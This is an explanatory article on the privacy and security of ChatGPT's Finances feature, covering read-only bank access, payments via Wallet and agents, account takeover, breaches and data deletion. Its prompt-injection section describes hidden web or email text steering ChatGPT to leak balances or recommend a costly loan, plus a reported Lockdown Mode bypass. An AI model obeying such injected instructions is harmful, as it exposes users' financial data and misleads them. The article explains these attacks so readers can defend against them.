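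The score is a weighted combination of a response's quality, as graded by experts, and its accuracy. OpenAI did not publish the weights or the separate scores. A score of 79 therefore does not mean that 79% of the answers were correct. With equal weights, it could reflect 90 for quality and 68 for accuracy, or the reverse. The more accurate model would be much safer for someone deciding how much to transfer to savings.

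OpenAI also left out the number of tasks, the tasks themselves and the margin of error, so it is hard to judge whether the 3.5-point difference between the two models is meaningful. It did not say whether the test used linked bank data. A model could do well on carefully written questions about debt or retirement and still count a card payment twice when working from real transactions.

The benchmark dates from May, and the model behind Finances may have changed since then. OpenAI does not name the model on the feature's help page. The scores therefore show how two models performed at launch, and current users could be getting better or worse answers.

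There appears to be no public independent test of how accurate Finances is. SiliconANGLE reported that GPT-5.5 Thinking scored 60% on another benchmark, FinanceAgent, which includes tasks such as analysing company earnings reports. Those tasks require financial reasoning, but the score is a poor guide to whether ChatGPT can sort a household's transactions or find its subscriptions.

Eric Hal Schwartz tested the feature on his own accounts for TechRadar. He asked how much he had spent on eating out that year, which subscriptions he was paying for and how his spending had changed that month. ChatGPT broke down his restaurant spending and pointed out that it had risen recently. It also asked about several large purchases at unfamiliar shops. When he explained that they were gifts, ChatGPT treated the purchases as unusual and concluded that his everyday spending had stayed fairly steady. He found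 the answers useful but did not report checking the totals against his bank statements.

In a later article, TechRadar's *ChatGPT Plus costs me $20 a month*, Schwartz described the results after two months. ChatGPT had found an $11.99 streaming add-on and a $9.99 music subscription that he had forgotten, and he cancelled both. It also flagged a $10 increase in his internet bill and suggested what to say to the provider, which restored the discount. These changes saved him $31.98 a month. He estimated that collecting takeaway meals instead of having them delivered saved another $35, for a total of about $67.

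The $31.98 is the stronger evidence because it came from real, recurring charges, and Schwartz could confirm the savings on his next bills. The $35 depended on how often he ordered food and whether he chose to change his habits. His experience shows that ChatGPT can find worthwhile savings in linked data, but not how many it misses, since he would probably not have known if it had overlooked a third forgotten subscription.

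## What read-only access rules out, and what it leaves possible

ChatGPT can read data from a linked account and give advice based on it, but the user has to carry out any transaction at the bank, broker or other institution. Ty Geri, a product lead at OpenAI, told Bloomberg at launch that the access was read-only, according to the Miami Herald's *ChatGPT adds financial tools to help you integrate accounts*. The limit applies to Finances, but other ChatGPT features can spend money or act on websites if the user sets them up to.

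### The actions ChatGPT cannot take

In its launch post, OpenAI said ChatGPT cannot see full account numbers or make any changes to linked accounts. The help page for Finances lists seven specific actions that ChatGPT cannot take. The table shows these alongside the help ChatGPT can give instead.

| ChatGPT cannot | ChatGPT can |
|---|---|
| Move money | Help work out how much the user could save |
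| Pay bills | List upcoming payments and recurring bills |
| Make trades | Show how a portfolio is allocated and how its holdings changed that day |
| Change retirement contributions | Explain the tradeoffs of contributing more |
| Open or close accounts | Discuss moving idle cash to an account with a higher yield |
| Change account settings | Show which connections need the user's attention |
| File taxes | Organise information and point out possible deductions or estimated payments |

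OpenAI's eighth item is that ChatGPT cannot act as the user's financial, legal, tax or investment adviser. This item concerns ChatGPT's legal role, while the other seven describe what the software can do.

Read-only access does not itself rule out cancelling a subscription, because that normally happens with the merchant, not the bank. ChatGPT found two forgotten subscriptions for TechRadar's reviewer, but he cancelled them himself.

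### Three places to enforce the limit

OpenAI, Plaid and the bank each control something that could stop ChatGPT from moving money.

When a user signs in through OAuth, the bank decides what the permission covers. If it covers only balances and transactions, the bank will reject an attempt to use it for a transfer. A bank password has no such limit, because it gives access to the same website the customer uses to send money. If a Finances connection still relies on a password, read-only access depends on how Plaid uses that password and what Plaid lets OpenAI request.

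Plaid divides its service into products, and an app has to request the ones it needs. Transactions, Investments and Liabilities supply records. Auth returns account and routing numbers, which an app can use to set up bank payments, and Transfer starts the payments. An app with access only to the three that supply records cannot use Plaid to send or collect money.

ChatGPT's language model produces text. To do anything else, it has to call a tool, which is a function that other software runs, such as one that retrieves last month's transactions. If Finances has no tool for transfers, ChatGPT cannot transfer money through it, however the user words the request. Giving the model a transfer tool and telling it not to use the tool would be a much weaker safeguard, because models sometimes ignore or misunderstand instructions.

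These limits also differ in how easy they are to remove. OpenAI could add a tool in a software update that few users would notice. Adding a payment product would also require Plaid's agreement. A broader bank permission would normally require the user to return to the bank's consent screen. A limit that OpenAI, Plaid and the bank all enforced would be hard to remove without the user finding out.

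OpenAI has not said which of these limits Finances uses. It has not published the Plaid products it requests, the permissions it gets from each bank or the tools it gives ChatGPT. The four kinds of data it says ChatGPT can access are all available without Auth or Transfer. The most likely explanation is therefore that OpenAI never requested the power to make payments, but neither company has confirmed this.

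The screens users see while linking an account describe the data they are about to share. If a screen mentions account and routing numbers, OpenAI may be receiving them even if ChatGPT cannot see them.

ChatGPT's general settings for connected apps cannot remove the limit either. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes four options:

- "Always ask" requires approval before ChatGPT reads information or makes a change.
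- "Allow read actions" lets it read without asking.
- "Allow low-risk actions" also lets it make minor changes.
- "Allow all actions" removes the approval prompts for everything the app supports.

OpenAI doesn't say which of these options, if any, Finances offers. Even "Allow all actions" would not enable transfers, because it covers only the actions an app already supports. For apps that do support payments, OpenAI says purchases and other financial transactions may need additional review. ChatGPT may refuse such an action without letting the user approve it.

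### Why account numbers matter

Read-only access does not protect an account if the data include enough information to take money from it. In the United States, an account number and a routing number, the nine-digit code that identifies a bank, can be enough to start a debit. People give both to an employer to receive pay, or to a utility company to pay a bill.

Suppose a gym collects $40 a month from a member's checking account. The gym sends the member's account and routing numbers and the amount to its own bank or payment company, which submits the debit through the Automated Clearing House (ACH), a US network for payments between bank accounts. The member's bank then takes $40 from the account, usually without asking the member first.

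The gym must have the member's authorisation, but the member's bank does not normally see it before paying, so someone who has stolen the numbers can falsely claim to have authorisation. The thief still needs a way into the network, such as a merchant that accepts bank payments without checking who owns the account. A victim who disputes the debit in time will usually get the money back, but may be short of cash until then.

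At launch, Javelin Strategy analyst Dylan Lerner similarly told American Banker that access to balances and transactions was different from access to usernames, passwords and account numbers.

Keeping account numbers out of ChatGPT removes one place they could leak from, though every paper check also has the account and routing numbers printed on it. When an app does need to make payments, some banks, such as Chase and PNC, reduce the risk by giving Plaid a substitute account number for bank transfers. That number stops working if the customer withdraws the app's access.

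OpenAI's promise covers only "full" account numbers, so ChatGPT may see part of one. Plaid commonly supplies the last few digits so that an app can tell two checking accounts apart, and those digits alone cannot start a debit.

The promise also covers only what ChatGPT can see, not what OpenAI stores. OpenAI could keep the promise by never collecting full account numbers, or by collecting them and withholding them from the model. Never collecting them would be safer, because an intruder could not steal them from OpenAI. The company has not said which it does.

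The linked data do not contain the full account number, but a bank statement that a user uploads to a chat may.

### A request to move $500 to savings

Suppose a user has checking and savings accounts at the same bank, has linked both and tells ChatGPT, "Move $500 to savings." ChatGPT cannot make the transfer, but it can check whether the user can afford it. In this invented example, it has the following figures:

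| Item | Source | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Available in checking | Linked account | $3,400 |
| Bills due before payday | Recurring charges in the transaction history | −$750 |
| Minimum the user wants to keep in checking | Financial memory | −$2,000 |
| Amount the user can move | Calculation | $650 |

The user can move $500 and still have $150 to spare, provided ChatGPT has complete data. If the data left out a $300 insurance bill due that week, the user could move only $350, and a $500 transfer would leave checking $150 below the minimum once the bills were paid.

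ChatGPT could also question whether savings is the best place for the money. Suppose the savings account pays 4% a year and the user owes at least $500 on a credit card that charges 24%. Over a year, $500 would earn about $20 in savings, but paying off $500 of the card debt would avoid about $120 in interest. The Paypers, a payments news site, gave a similar example in which ChatGPT uses a person's real debts and rates from linked accounts to suggest which card to pay down first and how much to pay.

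If the user still wants to make the transfer, they have to do it at the bank:

1. Sign in to the bank's website or app.
2. Choose checking as the source and savings as the destination.
3. Enter $500, choose a date and confirm.

If the savings account is at another bank, the user may first have to connect the two accounts there, and the transfer may take several business days.

The transfer does not appear in ChatGPT until the linked data next syncs. If the user asks that evening how much they can save, ChatGPT may still use the old checking balance of $3,400 and recommend moving the same $500 again. The user can avoid this by telling ChatGPT about the transfer or by waiting for the balances to update.

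A monthly transfer needs more care because it continues until the user or the bank stops it. ChatGPT can suggest the amount and may later detect that the checking account balance is getting low, but it cannot set up, reduce or cancel the transfer.

Read-only access prevents ChatGPT from carrying out poor advice, such as the $500 monthly transfer in OpenAI's launch example, but the advice can still do harm if the user follows it. Someone who sets up the transfer at their bank will run short by the same amount as if ChatGPT had done it. Setting it up themselves does give them a chance to check the figures first, which an automatic transfer might not.

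### What Intuit's apps add

The Paypers expected OpenAI to work on moving beyond read-only access. In its launch post, OpenAI had already said it wanted ChatGPT to help people act on its answers, and it gave two examples of what users would be able to do inside ChatGPT. Both involved Intuit, which owns the tax service TurboTax and the credit service Credit Karma. In one, a user would get a credit card recommendation, see their chances of approval and apply. In the other, a user would ask how a stock sale will affect their taxes, get an estimate and book a session with a local tax expert.

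Some of this was already possible when OpenAI wrote the post. Intuit (2026) had announced on 5 February that its apps were live in ChatGPT for Free, Plus and Pro users in the United States. The TurboTax app estimates a user's taxes or refund and lets them schedule a session with a tax expert. The Credit Karma app explains how members can improve their credit score and lets them shop for cards and loans they are more likely to get.

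These apps are separate from Finances. Users connect them by signing in to an Intuit account, and Intuit says its customers' data stay within its apps. Neither OpenAI nor Intuit has said that the TurboTax app can use a stock sale that appears in Finances, so users may have to enter the details again.

The status of OpenAI's two examples is therefore mixed:

| Step in OpenAI's examples | Status |
|---|---|
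| Get a tax estimate | Available in the TurboTax app |
| Book a tax expert | Available in the TurboTax app |
| Find cards the user is likely to get | Available in the Credit Karma app |
| Submit a card application inside ChatGPT | Not confirmed; Intuit's announcement mentions only shopping for cards |
| Use data from Finances in these steps | Not confirmed |

Card applications would have more serious consequences than anything Finances can do now. When someone applies for a card, the lender usually makes a "hard inquiry", which can lower the applicant's credit score, and approval gives them a new way to borrow. But the Plaid connection could remain read-only if the application went through Intuit.

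PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Now Helps You Pick a Credit Card* (2026) reported in August that Experian was building a financial marketplace in ChatGPT, one type of product at a time. Synchrony, which issues store cards for Amazon, Walmart and Lowe's, was working to let people pay with those cards without leaving the conversation.

An app from the cryptocurrency payment company MoonPay leaves payment to the user. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI and MoonPay Let ChatGPT Users Buy Crypto Without Leaving Chats*, the user says what they want to buy, the app creates a checkout link, and the user pays on MoonPay's website.

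### Purchases by dots

Dots, OpenAI's always-on agents, can buy things. OpenAI launched them on 29 September 2026, and each has its own cloud computer (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT*). They can do things like schedule meetings and make travel arrangements, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. OpenAI has since opened them to Plus subscribers.

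For Pro subscribers, dots can pay through Wallet, the feature that OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) announced on 13 November. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026) described how a purchase works:

1. The user adds a card once.
2. Before each purchase, the user reviews the items, the total and the chosen card.
3. The user approves the purchase with a security check, such as a face or fingerprint scan.
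4. The card network supplies a payment token, a substitute with its own card number, security code and expiry date.
5. The business charges the token, and the payment goes to the user's real card. Neither the business nor the dot receives the real card details from Wallet.

Wallet and Finances both hide account details from the AI, but they give it very different powers:

| | Finances | Wallet |
|---|---|---|
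| What the user connects | Bank, card, loan and investment accounts | A payment card |
| What the AI can do | Read the data and give advice | Pay for a purchase |
| When the user gives permission | When linking an account | When adding the card, and again for each purchase |
| What stays hidden from the AI | Full account numbers | Real card details |

A user could have the same credit card in both Finances and Wallet. Finances would read the card's balance and transactions through Plaid, while a dot could pay with it through Wallet. The purchase would then appear in Finances like any other card transaction. A dot can't use Wallet to move $500 from checking to savings, because Wallet only pays businesses by card.

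OpenAI may relax the approval rule for purchases. *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) reported that the company expects users to delegate more to their agents over time.

The Finances help page says ChatGPT can use linked data in regular conversations but does not mention dots, so it is unclear whether dots can use that data too. OpenAI's index of help articles, *ChatGPT*, lists a separate FAQ on what a dot can access and when it needs approval, which is worth checking before giving a dot any financial task.

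If dots can read the data, a dot could look at a user's checking balance before proposing a $400 flight, then buy it through Wallet once the user approves. The Plaid connection would still be read-only, but the same agent would have both the user's financial records and a way to spend money.

### Signing in to a bank in ChatGPT's browser

ChatGPT can also use a cloud browser to do tasks on websites where the user signs in. The risk differs from Wallet's because a bank's website normally lets a signed-in customer transfer money, pay bills and change settings. Plaid's product limits do not apply because Plaid is not involved.

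ChatGPT's agent mode can work through multi-step tasks in a browser. When a site requires a login, it pauses and asks the user to take control. OpenAI advises users to consider how sensitive a site's data is before signing in this way, and to avoid vague requests such as asking the agent to check their email and handle everything.

When OpenAI launched agent mode in July 2025, it said it had trained the model to refuse high-risk tasks such as bank transfers. That protection depends on the model recognising the task and refusing it, because the website itself would allow the transfer. People who want ChatGPT to be able to read their bank data but not move their money can link the account through Finances and avoid signing in to the bank in ChatGPT's browser.

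## Who else could see the linked data

Someone who obtained a person's linked data could not use ChatGPT to pay bills or move money, because ChatGPT's access to the accounts is read-only. But they could learn what the person earns, owes and buys, and use that to embarrass, pressure or deceive them. An outsider could get the data by taking over the ChatGPT account, breaking into OpenAI or Plaid, or planting malicious instructions in text that ChatGPT reads. The user could also expose the data by sharing a device or a chat.

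As of early December 2026, there appear to be no public reports of anyone stealing or leaking data from Finances. The OECD's *ChatGPT Launches Financial Management Feature, Raising Privacy Concerns* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor, calls the launch a plausible future hazard. The entry's summary is AI-generated and does not represent the OECD's official view.

### What transactions reveal

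This invented list shows five entries from one person's checking account in October:

| Entry | Amount | What a stranger might infer |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer clinic, every three weeks | $40 | The person is having cancer treatment |
| Donation to a mosque, every Friday | $25 | The person is Muslim and attends Friday prayers |
| Family law firm | $1,500 | The person is considering a divorce |
| Payday lender | $460 | The person has run short of money |
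| Café near an office, most weekdays | $6 | The person works nearby |

Any of these inferences could be wrong. The clinic payments might be for a parent's treatment, and the law firm might be handling an adoption. Other records can make a guess more certain, for example if the person opens an account in their own name and pays a deposit on a flat soon after paying the law firm. Even a wrong guess can do harm, because an abusive spouse who sees the payment to the law firm may act before finding out what it was for.

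The Record's *Experts warn of privacy risks* cites Ridhi Shetty, senior policy counsel at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US digital rights group. She said the data can reveal intimate details of a person's life, habits, vulnerabilities and relationships, even if ChatGPT cannot see full account numbers or change an account. She gave no examples, but the invented list supports her point because none of its inferences requires an account number.

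The data can also help a criminal steal money indirectly, even if the criminal can only read the records. Suppose a caller claims to work for the bank's fraud department and correctly names the customer's last three purchases. The customer may believe the call is genuine and read out a security code or transfer money to a "safe" account.

Finances can combine accounts at several institutions with a credit report and financial memories, so it can hold more information than any one bank has. Some of this information concerns other people. For example, if the user links a joint account, its transactions may include the other holder's purchases, even if that person does not use ChatGPT.

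### Takeover of the ChatGPT account

Diana Kelley, chief information security officer at the AI security company Noma Security, told The Record that view-only access was "meaningfully safer" than an agent that can move money or change accounts. But she did not consider it low-risk, because someone who takes over a ChatGPT account may get a combined picture of the user's balances, spending, investments, debts and goals. The intruder could ask ChatGPT which account holds the most cash or which debts are due soon, without having to study the records.

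Ram Varadarajan, chief executive of the security company Acalvio, said that keeping so much financial information on one platform makes it a valuable target, because a single breach could expose users' net worth and spending habits in detail. Without such a platform, an intruder would have to break into Chase, Fidelity and a mortgage lender separately to get the records of someone with accounts at all three.

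Any budgeting app that combines accounts is a similar target for attackers, but a ChatGPT account may also contain years of conversations about work, health or family. OpenAI recognised the danger of combining personal information with connected tools two weeks before it launched Finances. *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026) offered stronger protection against account takeover to people at higher risk of attack and anyone else who wanted it.

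The basic safeguard is multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity at sign-in. OpenAI's *Managing multi-factor authentication (MFA)* lists the options as a code from an authenticator app, text message or WhatsApp, a prompt on a trusted device, or a passkey. A passkey is a digital key that the user's device unlocks, often with a fingerprint or face scan. In its launch post, OpenAI encouraged Finances users to turn on multi-factor authentication but did not say they had to.

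Its protection depends on how the intruder gets in:

| Situation | Does multi-factor authentication help? |
|---|---|
| An intruder has the user's password from a leak at another website | Yes, because the password alone is not enough |
| The user types their password and a code into a fake ChatGPT page | Not reliably, because the intruder may use the code before it expires; a passkey resists this trick |
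| Malicious software copies a signed-in session from the user's computer | No, because the user has already passed the check |
| Someone picks up the user's unlocked laptop | No, if ChatGPT is already signed in |
| An intruder breaks into OpenAI's or Plaid's systems | No, because the intruder bypasses the user's login |

Privacy Guides' *OpenAI Introduces Advanced Account Security* (2026) describes the theft of signed-in sessions as a common attack. Turning on multi-factor authentication does not end existing sessions, so an intruder already in the account can stay there. To remove them, the user also has to select "Log out of all devices" in ChatGPT's security settings, which can take up to 30 minutes to work. If the user receives a request to approve a login they did not attempt, OpenAI advises them to deny it and reset their password.

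Advanced Account Security replaces the password with passkeys or physical security keys, shortens sessions and alerts the user to new logins. It also disables account recovery by email or text message, so someone who has broken into the user's email can't use it to reset the ChatGPT login. But if the user loses every key, including the recovery key, OpenAI's support staff can't restore the account.

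A flaw in ChatGPT can expose an account even when its login is carefully protected. In October 2026 the security company Parameter Labs showed that a malicious shared ChatGPT link could give an attacker control of a victim's signed-in session. The researchers tested the flaw only on their own accounts, and OpenAI fixed it on 26 October, eight days after they reported it. Published reports of the flaw do not mention Finances, but an attacker with control of a session could probably have reached financial data in the same account.

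Kelley also advised reviewing memory settings and deleting chats and memories that are no longer needed. This would limit what an intruder could find, though it would not keep one out.

### A breach at OpenAI or Plaid

An intruder who broke into OpenAI's systems could reach many people's data at once, most obviously their synced account data, financial memories and chats. A breach at Plaid could also affect people who have never used ChatGPT, because Plaid supplies data to thousands of other apps.

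The harm from a Plaid breach would depend heavily on how the account was linked. A stolen OAuth token would give a thief only limited access, which the bank could cancel. But a thief who stole a bank password from an older connection could try to sign in at the bank as the customer. The bank might still ask for a security code, so people with password-based connections have good reason to turn on multi-factor authentication at the bank as well as in ChatGPT.

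OpenAI cites Plaid's certification under ISO 27001, a standard for managing information security, and ISO 27701, which covers privacy. It also says Plaid complies with SOC 2, a framework under which an outside auditor examines a company's controls. These checks are evidence that Plaid has organised security procedures, but they can't guarantee that those procedures will prevent every intrusion. Plaid's encrypted connections protect data on the way to OpenAI, but not the copy OpenAI stores.

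OpenAI's help page for Finances describes Plaid's certifications but not how OpenAI encrypts its copy of synced account data or separates it from other ChatGPT data. OpenAI may well have strong protections, but users can't judge them from what it has published about Finances.

According to medianet's *Sicherheitslücke in ChatGPT entdeckt* (2026), a flaw reported in September could let one ChatGPT user obtain another's chats, files and data from connected apps. Researchers at the security company Check Point found a hidden channel between the two users' sessions. In one test, ChatGPT retrieved emails from the victim's connected Gmail account and passed them to the attacker's session. The victim saw a normal answer, with only a label beside it as a clue. OpenAI confirmed that it had shut down the internal service responsible.

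The test involved Gmail, and the report does not say whether the flaw could have exposed Finances data. It does show that a stranger could receive data from a connected app without the user's password or access to their device.

Kelley and Varadarajan warned about the danger to customers, so their warnings are compatible with Dylan Lerner's comment to American Banker that an ordinary Plaid connection may add no new security risk for banks. A bank that already shares data through Plaid does not have to open a new route into its systems for ChatGPT, but another company now holds a copy of its customer's records.

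Users can limit what a breach would expose by linking only the accounts they want help with. Someone looking for forgotten subscriptions, for example, may need to link their everyday card and checking account but not their retirement fund. Disconnecting accounts they no longer use in ChatGPT also reduces exposure once OpenAI and Plaid delete the data.

### Hostile text on web pages and in files

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions for ChatGPT in a web page, file or email, hoping it will follow them instead of the user's request. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (February 2026) warned that such attacks could make a system reveal sensitive information, and could do more harm when the system is connected to the web and to apps.

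Suppose a user asks ChatGPT whether they can afford a car loan advertised online. ChatGPT reads the lender's page and checks the user's income and debts. Hidden text on the page tells it to send the user's balances to an outside address. OpenAI's defences should then work in this order:

1. The model recognises that the instruction did not come from the user and ignores it.
2. If the model is fooled, a system called Safe Url checks whether information from the conversation is about to go to a third party.
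3. If Safe Url detects this, ChatGPT either shows the user the information and asks for approval, or blocks the transmission.

If both defences fail, the attacker receives the balances. The user can also defeat the last step by approving the request without reading it.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) says that most attacks the company knew of failed because the model refused to follow them. It also describes an attack that outside researchers reported in 2025, in which an email tried to make ChatGPT send an employee's details to an outside address. In testing with one particular user request, the attack worked 50% of the time. That figure applies only to that older attack, but it explains why OpenAI now designs its systems to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. In December 2025, according to Fortune (2025), OpenAI wrote that prompt injection would probably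 never be fully solved.

The software developer Simon Willison (2026) argues that data theft by prompt injection becomes possible when an AI system has private data, reads content from untrusted sources and can send data out. Removing any one of these conditions prevents the theft. Finances supplies the private data, and ChatGPT's web tools can supply the other two conditions.

OpenAI's strictest protection against such theft is Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that it began offering to personal accounts in June 2026. It restricts the ways data can leave ChatGPT, for example by limiting web browsing to saved copies of pages. But people cannot use it to protect a conversation about their linked accounts, because Finances is unavailable while the mode is on, according to OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode*.

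OpenAI says most users do not need Lockdown Mode, but its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, recommended it for people at higher risk, whether because of the types of data they work with or for other reasons. Willison inferred from the mode's existence that ChatGPT's default settings do not reliably stop a determined attacker. A typical Finances user may never face such an attacker, but would have only the default protections if they did.

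Users can turn off Lockdown Mode for a single chat, so someone could keep it on for most purposes and turn it off to ask about their money. That should make Finances available again in that chat, although OpenAI does not say so explicitly. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) reported a flaw that let attackers get around Lockdown Mode. OpenAI had fixed the flaw in September.

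A more practical precaution is to keep financial data separate from unfamiliar content. A user can ask about a lender's brochure in a temporary chat, where ChatGPT cannot use linked accounts or financial memories. They can then enter the loan's price and interest rate in a separate chat and ask what they can afford. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* similarly advises people to limit an agent to the data it needs and give it specific instructions.

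Prompt injection can also cause harm without sending any data out. Hidden text in the brochure might cause ChatGPT to recommend an expensive loan. Lockdown Mode would not prevent this, because it does not stop ChatGPT from reading malicious instructions in an uploaded file. The user would have to notice that the advice was poor.

OpenAI puts an "Elevated Risk" label on some features with risks that the industry's safeguards do not yet fully address. OpenAI's *Elevated Risk labels* does not indicate whether Finances has one. Finances probably has no label, because OpenAI offers labelled features on an early-access basis and now describes Finances as generally available, but an unlabelled feature can still carry some risk.

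### Shared devices and shared chats

Someone who picks up an unlocked phone or laptop, whether a thief, partner, relative or colleague, may be able to open Finances without a password. They would see the dashboard and could ask ChatGPT about anything in the linked accounts. A screen lock is the main protection, and logging out of ChatGPT helps on a shared computer. Neither protects people who share a ChatGPT login from each other, because anyone using that login can access the linked accounts.

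A temporary chat leaves nothing in the history for the next person to read, but it cannot use linked accounts, so the user would have to type in any figures they wanted to discuss. The dashboard would also remain available outside that chat.

Sharing a conversation is a separate risk. ChatGPT lets users create a link to a chat, and anyone with the link can read it. If a user asks for a plan to pay off $8,000 of credit card debt and sends the link to a friend, the friend can see any balances and purchases that appear in the chat, and so can anyone to whom the friend forwards the link. Multi-factor authentication does not prevent this, because the friend does not need to log in to the user's account.

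Before sharing a financial chat, users should read all of it, including earlier questions that may contain more detail than the final answer. They can find and delete old shared links under data controls in ChatGPT's settings. Deleting a link stops people from opening the chat through it, but doesn't remove screenshots or copies already made.

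## What is deleted when a user disconnects

When a user disconnects their accounts in ChatGPT, OpenAI promises to delete its synced copy of the account data within 30 days. It says Plaid will also delete the data tied to the ChatGPT connection within 30 days, in line with Plaid's policies. Disconnecting does not delete chats or financial memories, so an answer that mentions a bank balance can remain for years afterward.

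### Where the copies are

Each copy has its own control. The periods below are the longest the companies say deletion should normally take.

| Copy | What removes it | Stated period |
|---|---|---|
| Synced account data at OpenAI | Disconnecting Finances or removing the account in ChatGPT | 30 days |
| Data at Plaid from the ChatGPT connection | The same step | 30 days, under Plaid's policies |
| Data at Plaid from connections to other apps | Plaid Portal or Plaid's Privacy Request Form | None given |
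| Experian credit report at OpenAI | Disconnecting Experian in ChatGPT | 30 days |
| Chats | Deleting them one by one or all at once | Gone from view immediately, from OpenAI's systems in 30 days |
| Financial memories | Deleting them on the Finances page or in settings | 30 days under OpenAI's general policy |
| Temporary chats | Nothing; OpenAI deletes them automatically | 30 days |
| Files saved in ChatGPT's Library or Space | Deleting the file itself | 30 days |

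OpenAI promised in its launch post to delete its own synced copy, and its help page now adds that Plaid will delete its data within 30 days. Only OpenAI gives that deadline. Plaid's *End User Privacy Policy* (2025) says its systems are designed to delete personal data automatically when an app removes a connection, but doesn't say how soon.

### Removing an account or disconnecting Finances

A user can remove a single account in the Accounts tab of the Finances page, or disconnect Finances altogether in ChatGPT's settings. For example, someone who no longer wants help with their investments could remove a Fidelity account and keep their checking account linked. OpenAI applies the 30-day periods in both cases.

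Two accounts at the same bank can share an access token. If a user removes only a Chase credit card, for example, the connection has to stay open for their Chase checking account. OpenAI has not said whether Plaid deletes the card's data then or keeps it until the user disconnects Chase entirely.

PPC Land (2026), a marketing trade publication, reported that a disconnected account disappears from the Finances page immediately. OpenAI doesn't say on its pages how quickly this happens. A user who removes their bank accounts may also want to check whether Experian is still connected. Disconnecting Experian doesn't affect the user's credit file there.

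OpenAI promises to delete synced data when a user disconnects in ChatGPT. Users can also cut off access at many banks or in Plaid Portal, but OpenAI has not said whether it deletes its copy in those cases. According to Plaid's *How do I disconnect my financial accounts from an app*, disconnecting through the Portal only stops future sharing, and the app may keep the data it already has. The safest course is to disconnect in ChatGPT as well.

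### Deleting chats, files and memories

Deleting a chat also removes any linked account data stored in it, according to OpenAI's *How to Delete and Archive Chats in ChatGPT*. Archiving only hides the chat and leaves the data in place. Users can delete all their chats at once, including those in projects, under data controls. Neither the user nor OpenAI's support staff can restore a deleted chat, so anyone who wants to keep a repayment plan needs to copy it first.

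OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* explains that ChatGPT can save uploaded or newly created files separately from the chat, in Library or Space. If a user uploads a bank statement and later deletes the chat, the statement may still be saved in one of those places.

Memories are separate too. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, which covers the general memory feature, advises people to delete both the saved memory and the chat where they first shared the information. If they delete only the memory, ChatGPT may still find the fact in the old chat when the setting that lets it refer to past conversations is on. If they delete only the chat, the saved memory remains. The option "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT less likely to bring something up but does not delete the source.

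OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days for safety and debugging. It gives no separate period for financial memories.

### Using temporary chats

A temporary chat avoids most of this work because it stays out of the user's history. OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety. If the user saves the chat, it becomes a regular one and stays until they delete it.

OpenAI's help pages are inconsistent about whether a temporary chat can use memories. The Finances page rules this out, but *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* describes a "Personalized" mode, which can use existing memories, and an "Unpersonalized" mode, which cannot. Notebookcheck, a technology news site, found both options on a free account in Germany on 29 August 2026. OpenAI may have failed to update the Finances page, or it may exclude financial memories from personalised temporary chats. Choosing "Unpersonalized"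 prevents the chat from using any memories, but the user has to do so before sending the first message.

### Managing other apps in Plaid Portal

People who have used Plaid only with ChatGPT do not normally need Plaid Portal to delete their data. Portal is more useful to people who have also linked accounts to other apps. US users sign up with a phone number and email address, then see which accounts they have connected to which apps. Plaid says the list has a few exceptions.

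The Portal also shows the types of data each app receives. OpenAI has not said which data it requests for Finances, so the Portal could help users find out. It is safer to check before disconnecting, in case the entry disappears.

Two of the Portal's controls are easy to confuse:

- "Disconnect app" stops one app from receiving new data.
- "Delete from Plaid" removes an institution's data from Plaid and stops new data from reaching any app connected to it.

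If someone has linked the same checking account to ChatGPT and a budgeting app, disconnecting ChatGPT leaves the budgeting app connected, while "Delete from Plaid" disconnects both. Neither control deletes the data the apps already hold. Plaid warns that deleting an account in the Portal does not cancel permission to take payments, so an app that collects a monthly bill might still be able to charge the user.

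If a connection does not appear in the Portal, the user can send Plaid a Privacy Request Form. Plaid accepts these requests wherever the user lives, but may ask for identifying information first.

### A user who disconnects on 1 March

Suppose a user has linked a credit card with a $14,000 balance. They ask ChatGPT how to pay it off, and ChatGPT saves a financial memory that they want to clear the debt by December. On 1 March they disconnect Finances but do nothing else. The 30-day periods end on 31 March.

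| Copy | On 2 March | On 1 April | Further step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card balance and transactions synced to OpenAI | May remain | Should be gone, unless an exception applies | None |
| Card data at Plaid from the ChatGPT connection | May remain | Should be gone, unless an exception applies | Plaid Portal, if another app uses the card |
| Chat about the $14,000 debt | Remains | Remains | Delete the chat |
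| Goal of clearing the debt by December | Remains | Remains | Delete the memory and any chat that mentions it |

If the user deletes the chat and the memory on 1 April, the 30-day period for those copies ends on 1 May. If they had deleted them on 1 March, all four copies should have been gone by the end of March.

The old chat can also distort later advice. ChatGPT no longer receives new balances, so if the user has reduced the debt to $11,000 by June, it may still plan around the old balance of $14,000.

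### What the companies may keep for longer

OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (version dated 18 May 2026) allows the company to keep deleted data for longer than 30 days for legal, security or safety reasons, such as complying with a subpoena. OpenAI may also keep data from banned accounts to prevent further abuse, and it keeps a record of each deletion request to verify that it complied.

Another exception is content that OpenAI has already de-identified and separated from the user's account, which can happen when the user's settings allow OpenAI to use their chats to improve its models. Deleting the original chat does not remove this content. OpenAI promises not to try to re-identify it unless the law requires it. However, a chat that mentions someone's employer, salary and town may still identify them even after their name is removed.

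OpenAI updated its privacy policy on 10 September 2026. A help page it revised this autumn still lists de-identification, security and legal obligations as the exceptions to deleting chats. The Finances help page lists no exceptions to OpenAI's deletion of synced account data. But the May policy treats data from connected services as user content, so the general exceptions probably apply to synced account data too.

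Plaid may keep data after an app removes a connection if:

- the user still has an active connection to another app through Plaid;
- Plaid needs the data for a product or service the user requested;
- the law requires Plaid to keep them;
- Plaid needs them to prevent fraud, protect privacy, provide support or investigate misuse;
- Plaid has aggregated or anonymised them so that nobody can reasonably re-identify the person;
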